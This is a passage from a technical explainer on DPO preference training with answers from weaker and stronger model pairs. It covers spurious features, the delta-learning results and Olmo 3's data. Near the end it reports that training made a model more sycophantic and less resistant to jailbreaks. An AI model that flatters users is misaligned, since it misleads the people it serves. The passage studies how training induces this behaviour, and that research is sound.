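The last assumption often fails. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) points out that the ratio can diverge when one source produces answers that the other never would, and replaces the ratio with a bounded version. A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, but the settings used to generate data often set many of these probabilities to zero. Curci and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9, which at each step keeps only the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues always took the most likely next word, so each source had only one possible answer per prompt. The ratio for that answer is then infinite unless the two models write the same text.

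In such cases the formula is of little use for whole texts, but it still works for features that recur across prompts. Suppose a reward model can detect only whether an answer has bullets. The same algebra applies with "has bullets" and "has no bullets" in place of a and b, and two sources that both use bullets some of the time overlap on this feature.

### A worked example with bullets

Suppose 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected answers have bullets, and the sources differ in nothing else. Only the chosen answer has bullets in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and only the rejected answer does in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. In the remaining 38%, both or neither have them. A rule that picks the bulleted answer when there is only one, and otherwise guesses, is right in 56% + 38% / 2 = 75% of pairs.

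The best score for bullets is log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 and the best score for no bullets is log(0.2/0.7) = −1.25. The gap is 2.23, the logarithm of 9.33. With β = 1, DPO's optimum therefore multiplies the odds of using bullets by 9.33, so a model that used bullets half the time would use them about 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 9.33 to the tenth power, about five billion, and the model practically never writes an answer without bullets. Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as the usual range for β, so the second case is the relevant one.

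The table compares this with SFT on the chosen answers, which ideally makes the model use bullets exactly as often as they do.

| Bullets before training | Ideal SFT | DPO optimum, β = 1 | DPO optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, like the rejected source | 80% | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 80%, like the chosen source | 80% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% | 80% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

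Pan and colleagues point out that when β = 1 and the reference model writes the rejected answers, DPO's optimum exactly matches the source of the chosen answers. The first row shows this special case. In every other DPO entry, the trained model uses bullets more than either source does, and in the last row SFT and DPO move the model's bullet use in opposite directions.

Won and colleagues' formula shows how a small difference between sources can have a large effect. Suppose the reference model writes the chosen answers and uses bullets half the time, and a developer wants the trained model to use them only 20% of the time. The rejected answers would need bullets 80% of the time if β = 1, but only 53.5% of the time if β = 0.1. At the lower β, a gap of 3.5 percentage points between chosen and rejected answers, which a person reading the data would probably not notice, lowers the optimal rate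 of bullet use by 30 points.

### Why real training stops short

Models trained with DPO at β = 0.1 do not usually put bullets in every answer, because training ends long before it reaches the optimum. A smaller β moves the optimum further away. To reach it, the log-odds of using bullets have to rise by 2.23 with β = 1 and by 22.3 with β = 0.1. The gradient is also proportional to β, so a smaller β makes each step smaller. If the log-odds were a single number adjusted by plain gradient descent, getting equally close to the optimum would take 100 times as many steps with β = 0.1 as with β = 1. Common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradient, which removes part of this slowdown, but the distance is still ten times as great.

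Preference training is also short and uses small learning rates. Geng and colleagues made one pass over each dataset with learning rates below one millionth, and Curci and colleagues stopped after 1,000 steps. Both groups tried several settings and kept the one that did best on held-out data, which tends to rule out runs where the model learned a habit so strongly that its answers got worse.

Both groups used a length-normalised form of DPO, which divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens, so their β values can't be compared directly with those in standard DPO. Geng and colleagues set β to 5 or 10. For an answer of 250 tokens, β = 5 multiplies the log-ratio by only 0.02, which makes it less cautious than β = 0.1 without length normalisation.

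Other features also slow the process, because each pair changes the model less as the gap between the two answers' scores widens. If correctness, length and vocabulary have already opened a gap of 4, the model gives the wrong order a probability under 2%. Training then does little to raise the score for bullets, even if that score is still well below 2.23. How the credit is divided depends on which features the network learns first, and the formula doesn't show this because it describes only the end point.

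The exact ratio between whole texts would be far more extreme than in the bullet example. At the optimum, the average gap between the chosen and rejected scores equals KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p). If two models differ by only 0.1 per token in each direction, the gap over 300 tokens is 60, and the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins is almost exactly 1. With β = 0.1, training would have to change the difference between the two texts' log-probabilities by 600. No ordinary training run does this, so the optimum is more useful for showing which direction the loss pushes the model than for predicting where it will finish.

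### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci and colleagues use a simpler measure that does not depend on how training goes. They ask how often someone could pick the chosen answer by looking at one feature alone. They count a pair as half right when both answers have the feature or neither does, since the choice is then a guess. The ideal accuracy for a spurious feature is 1/2. The feature can still appear in the data, as long as it is equally common in chosen and rejected answers.

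Write p_f for the share of the chosen source's answers that have feature f, and q_f for the share of the rejected source's answers. Their first proposition says that in a fixed pair

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 · |p_f − q_f|

For the proof, suppose first that p_f is at least as large as q_f, so the best rule is to pick the answer with the feature. The rule is right when only the chosen answer has it, with probability p_f(1 − q_f), and half right when the two answers match:

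accuracy = p_f(1 − q_f) + 1/2 · [ p_f q_f + (1 − p_f)(1 − q_f) ] = 1/2 + 1/2 · (p_f − q_f)

If q_f is larger, the best rule picks the answer without the feature, and the sign of the difference flips. If one source uses bullets in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, the accuracy is 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 75%, as before.

Curci and colleagues assume that the two answers are independent, but the result also holds when they are not, as with edited copies. The accuracy is always 1/2 plus half the difference between the probability that only the chosen answer has the feature and the probability that only the rejected one does. Adding the probability that both have it to each of these gives p_f and q_f, so the difference is p_f − q_f however the two answers are related.

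#### More data and different kinds of prompt

Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change the gap, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of pairs. The measured accuracy of the bullet rule tends to get closer to 75%, which gives a learner better evidence that bullets predict the label. Random label errors do average out with more data, so a developer used to that kind of noise may wrongly expect extra pairs to help here too.

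A gap can also be invisible in the dataset as a whole. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics questions and half are casual conversation. On the mathematics questions, the chosen source uses bullets in 80% of its answers and the rejected source in 30%. In conversation, these figures are reversed. Both sources use bullets in 55% of their answers overall, so a rule that always prefers bullets is right half the time. But a rule that prefers bullets in mathematics and plain text in conversation is right 75% of the time.

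A language model receives the prompt as input, so it can easily learn such a rule. With β = 1, the optimum for a model that starts at 50% would be 90% for mathematics and 10% for conversation. Curci and colleagues prove that their formula holds within any group of prompts, with p_f and q_f measured in that group. Counting a feature across the entire dataset can therefore miss the problem. They expect the problem to be common because many formatting habits are specific to one kind of task, such as putting a final mathematical answer in a box.

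#### What pooling can and cannot do

When the models behind the two answers change from prompt to prompt, the gap p_f − q_f changes too, and may change sign. Curci and colleagues' second proposition replaces the fixed gap with its average over the dataset:

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 · | average of (p_f − q_f) |

Suppose every pair has one answer from a model that uses bullets 80% of the time and one from a model that uses them 30% of the time. If the first model writes the chosen answer in half the pairs, the gaps cancel and the accuracy is 50%. If it writes the chosen answer in 70% of pairs, the average gap is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the accuracy is 60%.

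For a feature such as length to cancel out fully, the choice between answers must depend only on quality. A judge that favors bullet points, for example, would prevent bullet points from canceling out. The feature must also be unrelated to quality across the models in the pool. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, length will predict the label however many models contribute. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this exception and leave it for future work. Finally, the models must vary within each kind of prompt. If one pair of models writes all the mathematics answers and another writes all the conversation, the pool amounts to two fixed pairs.

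The second condition is hard to meet because it must hold for combinations of features as well as single ones. Imagine three models, A, B and C, in order of strength. A and C use bullets often and B rarely does. The dataset pairs A with B and B with C equally often, and always marks the stronger model's answer as chosen. The gaps in bullet use cancel across the two pairings, so bullets don't predict which answer is chosen. A learner that can recognise each model by its vocabulary could still get every label right by ranking A above B and B above C. Pooling makes any one shortcut less reliable, but it does not stop a reward model from learning which models' answers are usually chosen.

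### When a judge sets the labels

The link between source and label is weaker when a judge compares two models' answers, because either model can win. If the judge prefers the first model's answer in a share w of pairs, a guess based only on authorship is right in a share w or 1 − w of pairs, whichever is larger. A guess based on a feature that separates the two models imperfectly is right less often. The table uses the same bullet frequencies, 80% for the first model and 30% for the second, and assumes that bullets help predict the winner only by indicating which model wrote each answer. The last two columns apply to a learner that sees only bullets and starts at 50%.

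| First model's win rate | Accuracy of the bullet rule | DPO optimum, β = 1 | DPO optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (fixed pair) | 75% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 80% | 65% | 74% | Nearly 100% |
| 60% | 55% | 58% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the learner cannot detect quality, using a judge does not make the source harmless, because even a 60% win rate leads to heavy use of bullets at a small β. If the learner can score both answers for quality, and the judge's labels depend only on quality and follow the Bradley–Terry model, then knowing who wrote the answers adds no information about the label, and the best score for bullets is zero. In a fixed pair, however, authorship sets the label directly, so even a learner that measured quality perfectly would lower its loss by adding the full 2.23 for bullets, provided that bullets and quality are unrelated within each source.

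More data and a more capable learner should therefore help the reward model rely on quality rather than bullet points when the judge responds only to quality. When the chosen answer always comes from one model and the rejected answer from another, they should instead help it recognise which model wrote each answer.

### The bold-heading experiment

Geng and colleagues' bold-heading experiment is the most direct demonstration of a model learning the difference between two sources. They added a request for bold sections to prompts from an existing SFT dataset. To produce the training answers, they gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct versions of the prompts that specified an exact number of sections, and checked the number with a program. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples. Because one model wrote all the answers, the two "sources" are two instructions, and their answers differ mainly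 in the number of headings.

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

The two control experiments fit the theory well. When both answers have three headings, p and q are the same, the ratio is 1 for every answer, and the optimum is the reference model. In that experiment, the average number of headings barely moved. When the labels were reversed, the average fell to 1.1, lower than in any training answer, so DPO moved the model past the chosen answers whether the pairs favored more headings or fewer.

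The figure of 81.1 also comes from answers that no one would want. In the example that Geng and colleagues print, the model went from 5 bold sections to 89 by putting almost every word in bold. They used the number of headings as the measure of quality in this experiment and picked the best of several training settings on held-out prompts, which would favour runs with more headings. Averages can also mislead here. SFT on answers with nine headings gave an average of 24.6, while ideal imitation would give 9. A few answers with very many headings could account for much of the excess.

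The formula alone does not predict 81.1. Chosen answers always had three headings and rejected answers always had two, so the sources did not overlap, and the data contained no evidence about an answer with 80 headings. A learner that treated each number of headings as a separate category would have produced three every time. Pan and colleagues similarly prove that, in the idealised case, DPO does not change the probability of an answer that neither source could have written. Their proof gives each answer its own adjustable score, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all answers.

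The network evidently learned something closer to "more headings are better" and applied it far outside the range of its training data. Suppose instead that the number of headings followed a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of 3 in chosen answers and 2 in rejected ones. Each extra heading would then raise the best score by log 1.5, or about 0.41, without limit. If the reference model's counts were also Poisson, with an average of 5.9, DPO's optimum would average 8.9 headings with β = 1, 45 with β = 0.2 and 340 with β = 0.1.

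This kind of generalisation probably also explains why DPO on the Qwen pairs made a model more sycophantic, even though Blank and colleagues found no sycophancy in the data for the ratio to reward. The trained model must have learned other differences between the larger and smaller Qwen models and carried them over to conversations unlike any in the dataset.

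## Treating the stronger model's answer as the better one

A developer who marks every answer from the stronger model as chosen will mislabel some pairs, but there are good reasons to do it. It saves the cost of a judge. A model that is better on average also tends to write the better answer to a given prompt, and random labeling errors partly cancel over many pairs. Most importantly, neither model has to be as good as the one in training. SFT stops helping once a model is about as good as the answers it imitates, but training on these pairs can still improve it, which is valuable to developers who have no source of better answers.

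Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that preference training on some natural preference pairs makes a model better than the chosen answers in those pairs. These chosen answers are no better than what the model can already write, so SFT on them is useless or harmful. They do not claim that any two models of unequal strength will produce such pairs.

### Training on answers no better than the model's own

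Geng and colleagues first removed every UltraFeedback answer by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. The remaining answers came from 14 older models and kept GPT-4's labels. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family each answered 50,000 prompts. The larger model then trained on its own answers as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, so the chosen answers were all examples of what it already did. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks.

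| Trained model and data | Before | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, own answers over its sibling's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The gains from DPO are small, but SFT on the same chosen answers made the model worse in all three cases. In the last experiment, scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks, and Geng and colleagues had used only one of them to pick the training settings.

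In the full-scale test, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used a GPT-4o judge and answers from models such as Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers kept the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and the 264,806 prompts left after they removed duplicates. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one, which cut the computation for generating answers to about 6% of the original. GPT-4o gave the new chosen answers an average of 3.98 out of 5, against 4.44 for the originals. Two other datasets used even weaker pairs. The scores in this table are averages over 11 benchmarks.

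| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, judge-labelled | Many models | 63.0 |

The model trained on the best weak pairs matched the one trained on the judged data. Its lead of 0.4 points means little, since Geng and colleagues reported the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 developers had done. Nearly all the lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by a language model. On the other ten benchmarks, both models average 66.1.

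However, Qwen 2.5 3B is stronger than the model being trained, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on MATH, a set of competition problems. It scores 63.1 to Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 after training could be ordinary learning from a better source. The gain on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, is harder to explain this way. Qwen's score of 64.0 was below Tülu's 71.3, and DPO still raised Tülu's to 78.6.

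The Llama pairs gave a similar result on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The 3-billion-parameter Llama solves 75.7% of them, and Tülu-3-8B-SFT solves 76.0%. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, report that DPO raised Tülu's score to 81.5%, whereas SFT on the weak data lowered it to 46.4%. That is far below the Llama model's score, so imitating a slightly weaker model does not explain the whole loss.

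The recipe also worked on a different starting model. OLMo-2-7B-SFT rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with OLMo 2's own judged data. Tülu-3-8B-SFT reached 62.4 when DPO was replaced with SimPO, a preference loss that needs no reference model. These models all had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Geng and colleagues list larger models as an open question.

### How large the gap should be

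Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 21 possible pairs. For each pair, Geng and colleagues built a dataset with the larger model's answers as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on it. They measured the average quality gap in each dataset by having GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each Qwen model on a scale from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data lay on the flat part of the same curve, which may be why the higher quality of its chosen answers brought no advantage.

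The quality of the chosen answers mattered mainly at the low end. When Qwen 1.5B wrote the chosen answers, the gain was smaller than the gap alone would predict, probably because that model is much weaker than the one being trained. Once the source of those answers was about as good as the trained model, using a better source added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and it kept improving with their quality. Yet even SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers gained less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter one. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already trained on human and GPT-4o answers, so more SFT may have had little to add.

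Two of the 21 datasets, which paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, made the model worse. During training on them, the log-probabilities of both answers fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both sources are much better than the trained model, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. A positive quality gap between the two answers is therefore not enough to ensure improvement, and they leave open which other properties a pair needs.

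### How often size gives the right label

GPT-4o relabelled the best dataset, in which Qwen 2.5 3B's answers were chosen over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, and agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of pairs. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, against 63.4 with the size-based ones, so changing nearly a fifth of the labels made little difference overall. The main exception was AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse there, and its answers were about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o favoured longer answers when labelling.

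A label can match a judge's preference and still be wrong. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares size-based labels with known correct answers for seven pairs of models. Among answer pairs where exactly one answer matched the key, the labels were correct 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on multi-step search tasks, but only 66.3% to 66.8% of the time on reasoning tasks. Such pairs made up only 17.6% to 23.6% of all answer pairs. In the rest, both answers matched the key or neither did, so anything a model learned from them had to come from something other than the final answer.

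### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input x is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution. The correct label is 1 if x lies on the positive side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to a direction θ\*, and 0 otherwise. A model is also a direction, θ, with its own plane, and it mislabels only the inputs that fall between the two planes. Its error rate is therefore the angle between θ and θ\* divided by 180 degrees. Models that are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time are 36, 54 and 72 degrees off, respectively. The proof measures a model's strength by the cosine of this angle, α, which is 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31 for these three models.

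For each input, the stronger teacher θ_c supplies the chosen label y_c and the weaker teacher θ_r supplies the rejected label y_r. The loss is simply

loss = −[ log p(y_c|x) − log p(y_r|x) ]

and one training step on it moves the student by a multiple of (y_c − y_r)x. When the teachers agree, the student does not move. Averaged over all inputs, the movement is proportional to

v = θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

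which is the difference between the teachers' directions after scaling both to length 1. Each of these directions has a part along θ\*, of length α, and a perpendicular part that represents the teacher's errors. Subtraction leaves α_c − α_r along θ\*, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the more accurate one, however poor both may be. It also cancels any errors that the two share. But where their errors differ, the difference remains in v and pulls the student sideways.

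Condition C1 requires the useful part to outweigh the sideways pull:

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) − α_0⟨e_0, e_v⟩ > 0

Here α_0 is the student's cosine, e_0 is the part of the student's direction (also scaled to length 1) that is perpendicular to θ\*, and e_v is the perpendicular part of v. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large and positive when two vectors point the same way. The condition fails if the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing mistakes more than the teachers' gap in accuracy corrects them.

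Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the inner product is close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that, for a student with 80% accuracy and random teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs satisfy C1 once the number of dimensions, d, exceeds 2,000.

The improvement is small, however. If the errors of all three models are exactly perpendicular to one another, the harmful term vanishes, and stopping at the best point takes the student from 80.0% to 80.2%. Going about twice as far along v cancels the gain, and endless training leaves the student pointing along v itself, where it is right 57% of the time and worse than either teacher. The theorem avoids this by fixing the number of steps in advance. Since the gain is small even at the best stopping point, large gains such as Tülu's need some further explanation.

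The setting is also very different from language model training. An answer is a single bit with no length or style, the loss has no reference model, and the proof gives the student fresh examples at every step. The assumption hardest to carry over to language models is that the teachers' errors are random. Two Qwen models differ in systematic habits, and the trained model may have learned some of the same habits from similar data. If it already uses too many bullets, and the stronger teacher uses more of them than the weaker one, the harmful term is positive and may be large. Curci and colleagues extend the theorem's notion of noise to cover such habits and argue that they can damage training even when the chosen teacher is better. C1 allows for this, since the proof guarantees success only for teachers that resemble random draws, and two models from the same family may not resemble them.

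### Gaps between models and gaps within a pair

The gap between two models' average abilities is a poor guide to the gap in quality between the answers in any single pair. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, studied both gaps in reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering. They trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on 16,500 mathematics problems, using answers from s1 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and Nemotron models with 4 to 49 billion.

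Weak pairs worked for reasoning in an initial experiment. Training a model to prefer s1-7B's answers over s1-3B's, without checking any of them, helped about as much as training it to prefer correct over incorrect answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning on s1-7B's answers lowered performance, while fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's raised it.

They then kept s1-3B as the rejected source and made the chosen source progressively stronger. Scores on mathematics, the subject of the training data, hardly changed, but scores on science and coding kept rising. To see what had changed in the data, they had a judge model rate each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including step coherence (whether each step follows from the previous one), factuality (whether the answer uses the facts of the problem correctly) and signal-to-noise (how little of the answer is padding).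 The table shows the chosen source's average lead over s1-3B.

| Chosen source | Step coherence | Factuality | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 1.54 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-8B | 2.01 | 1.70 | 1.18 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 1.77 | 1.34 |

The continued gains seem to conflict with the plateau that Geng and colleagues found at a gap of 0.55, since nearly all of these gaps are larger. However, the two studies used different judges and scoring criteria, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The results also conflict less when the benchmarks are considered separately. Lee and colleagues also found little further improvement in mathematics, and Geng and colleagues averaged over tasks that their broad set of prompts mostly covered. Gains on subjects outside the training data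 may level off at a larger gap.

Another explanation is that other things changed along with the size of the gap. With the rejected source fixed, a stronger chosen source also means better chosen answers. Some of the chosen sources came from the trained model's own family, and one, Nemotron-8B, was the trained model itself. The three strongest sources also have almost the same lead in step coherence, so that lead can explain little of any difference between them. An experiment that varied the gap while holding the quality and family of the chosen source constant would better isolate the gap's effect.

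#### Right and wrong answers from one model

Lee and colleagues also tested whether correctness drives the gains. Nemotron-4B wrote every answer to 3,500 problems, and Nemotron-8B trained on four combinations of them: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. All four raised its mathematics score from about 71.1%, with results ranging from 71.9% for incorrect over incorrect to 73.0% for correct over incorrect. On science, the four scores ranged from 56.63% for incorrect over correct to 57.26% for correct over incorrect.

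Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. That is plausible for pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong. It is harder to see why a model would improve by learning to prefer wrong answers to right ones, unless the wrong answers happened to be better reasoned. A general effect of training could also explain the improvement. Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint of each run, which tends to raise every result slightly above the starting point. They could have trained on the same answers with random labels to measure how much of the gain had nothing to do with the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

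#### Selecting 5,000 pairs

In the last experiment, Lee and colleagues ranked the s1-32B over s1-3B pairs by how much the two answers differed in a given quality, such as step coherence, and trained on only the top 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. Training on 5,000 pairs gave scores on hard mathematics problems within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500. Even training on 1,000 pairs improved on the untrained model by up to 2.3 points. Ranking by step coherence gave the best or nearly the best results most consistently, but the rankings overlap heavily. The top 1,000 pairs for step coherence and for coherence of overall strategy were 87% the same.

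A judge can therefore be worth its cost to a developer even when authorship sets the labels, because it can discard pairs from which the model would learn little. However, the comparison was with the full set, not with 5,000 pairs picked at random. Preference training often works best on only part of the available data, so some of the efficiency may have come simply from using fewer pairs.

### Olmo 3's preference data

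*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thoroughly documented use of the method in a released model. Olmo 3 has a Think version, which reasons at length, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both trained on pairs in which Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected one.

The Think data paired answers from two Qwen models because pooling needs many models, and few open ones at the time showed their reasoning. SFT on the larger Qwen's answers had also stopped helping. It lowered the average of a 7-billion-parameter development model from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on those answers paired with the smaller Qwen's raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. The larger model, Qwen 3 32B, averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks, but Ettinger and colleagues suspect that its answers were still worse than the SFT data the development model had already seen.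 The benefit of DPO lasted through later training. After the same reinforcement learning, a model that had been through DPO averaged 74.1 and one that had skipped it averaged 71.9, although these figures come from single runs.

For Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues compared this method with judged pairs. They first updated the UltraFeedback procedure with newer models in the pool and GPT-4.1 as the judge, but found no improvement over the older OLMo 2 data. They suspected that nearly all the new models were too good, so the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. So they made sure that weaker models always contributed answers, and used the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one.

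| Preference data for a 7-billion-parameter development model | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 preference data | 55.5 |
| Updated judged pairs | 55.4 |
| Judged pairs, weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair together | 60.4 |

The two methods tie on average but have different strengths. Training on the unjudged Qwen pairs gave a higher score on MATH (79.1 versus 72.6) but a lower one on IFEval (78.6 versus 82.3), where the model had scored 83.2 before preference training. Combining the two methods raised the average, which Ettinger and colleagues read as a sign that the two signals complement each other. But more than two-thirds of that improvement came from BigBenchHard, a set of reasoning puzzles, where the score rose from 49.5 with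 the Qwen pairs alone to 66.9 with both methods.

The final Instruct data covers 259,922 prompts, including 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The two versions of each conversation differ only in the last reply, where GPT-4o's is chosen over GPT-3.5's or the larger Qwen model's over the smaller one's. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on a set of logic puzzles stopped rising at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics were still improving, so the team treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

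#### The length filter

The larger Qwen usually writes longer answers. The chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the unjudged pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs. Models trained on either set became wordy. Ettinger and colleagues therefore filtered the chat and multi-turn data, keeping only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. They left the length bias in the rest of the data because longer answers help with reasoning tasks.

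The filter lowered scores on mathematics after DPO, but the model that wrote shorter answers did better after reinforcement learning, perhaps because it wasted fewer of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer. The filter is only a partial defence against source cues, even where it applies. If the chosen answer were always 60 tokens longer than the rejected one, every pair would pass the filter and length would still predict every label.

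#### Other open models

Ettinger and colleagues cite SmolLM3 as a model that used such pairs before Olmo 3. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes it as a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without extended reasoning. Other developers score answers instead. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 pairs for a small language model. For writing tasks, the developers sampled answers and used scores from a reward model trained in-house to form the pairs. For safety, they considered using refusals written by people as the chosen answers, but instead had the trained model write its own under a special instruction, so both answers in those pairs come from the same model. A method's adoption is weak evidence about what a model learns from it, because a developer may choose the method for its cost and its benchmark scores.

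### Whether the gains come from quality or from the source

Geng and colleagues support their account by reversing the labels. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer a smaller Llama model's answers to its own, its average score fell by 0.7 points instead of rising by 0.4. This shows that the gain from DPO depends on the labels. The test can't separate quality from source, because swapping the labels reverses both. The best score for an answer changes from log(p/q) to log(q/p), so every feature changes sign, including correct arithmetic and bullet points. If the entire gain had come from a habit of the larger model that benchmarks happen to reward, reversed labels would have discouraged that habit and lowered the scores too.

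Several other results have the same weakness. Among the 21 Qwen pairs, models that differ more in quality usually also differ more in size, which probably makes them easier to tell apart. In the Olmo 3 experiments, adding weak models and rejecting the worst answer increased the quality difference, but also made it more likely that a recognisably weak model wrote the rejected answer. GPT-4o's relabelling only slightly weakened the link between source and label, since a learner that always chose the larger Qwen model's answer would still have matched 80.5% of the new labels.

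Experiments that hold the source constant are more informative. In Lee and colleagues' four combinations, one model wrote every answer, so swapping correct and incorrect answers did not change the source. On science, choosing correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones beat the reverse by 0.6 points. This is evidence that DPO can learn from quality alone, but the effect is small. The results from the weak UltraFeedback pairs are consistent with this. Many models wrote those answers and a judge labelled them, so authorship predicted the labels less well than when one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. DPO still raised the averages by 0.6 and 1.2 points.

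The gain also depended on the kind of benchmark. More than a third of Tülu-3-8B-SFT's total gain from the Qwen pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, where a judge may reward style. The other ten benchmarks still rose by 4.4 points on average, and most of them have answers that a program can check. Writing out the steps can make an arithmetic answer correct, which formatting such as bold type can't do, and Geng and colleagues found pairs in which the larger Qwen explained its reasoning and the smaller one gave only an answer. That habit is one of the differences between the two sources, and on such problems it is also a difference in quality.

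A preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain Geng and colleagues' results. In the Qwen 2.5 data, chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and rejected ones 777, probably because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the limit. However, a few very long failures could raise the rejected average even if chosen answers were longer in ordinary pairs, so the averages do not completely rule out a length preference.

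Traits on which the stronger model is worse provide a different test, because learning from quality and learning from source should change the trained model in opposite directions. Geng and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.6, lower than Qwen 2.5 1.5B at 71.1. After DPO on answers from these two models, Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7, as it would if the model had learned the difference between its sources. The rise in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced to Qwen 3 pairs fits the same pattern.

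The Llama pair fits this pattern less well. The larger Llama resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one, by 80.5 to 74.4, yet training on their answers also lowered Tülu's resistance, to 82.0. The judged Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts shared by all of these datasets caused part of the decline. The Qwen pair caused the largest drop, so the source of the answers may also have had an effect, but one such comparison isn't enough to establish that.

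## Problems when one model writes every chosen answer

Curci and colleagues found that training on answers from one fixed pair of models can produce smaller gains than training on judged data. Blank and colleagues found that it can also give the trained model an unwanted habit.

### Smaller gains than with judged data

Curci and colleagues started from the OLMo 2 1B preference data, which developers had designed for OLMo2-1B-SFT. Many models wrote the answers in that data, and a judge labelled them. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts but had two models from one family answer them again, always marking the larger model's answer as chosen. They did this with five pairs of models and trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on each version. The table shows how the model's benchmark scores changed, in percentage points.

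| Preference data | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (many models, judge) | +7.79 | +4.53 | +0.60 | +6.29 | +4.80 |
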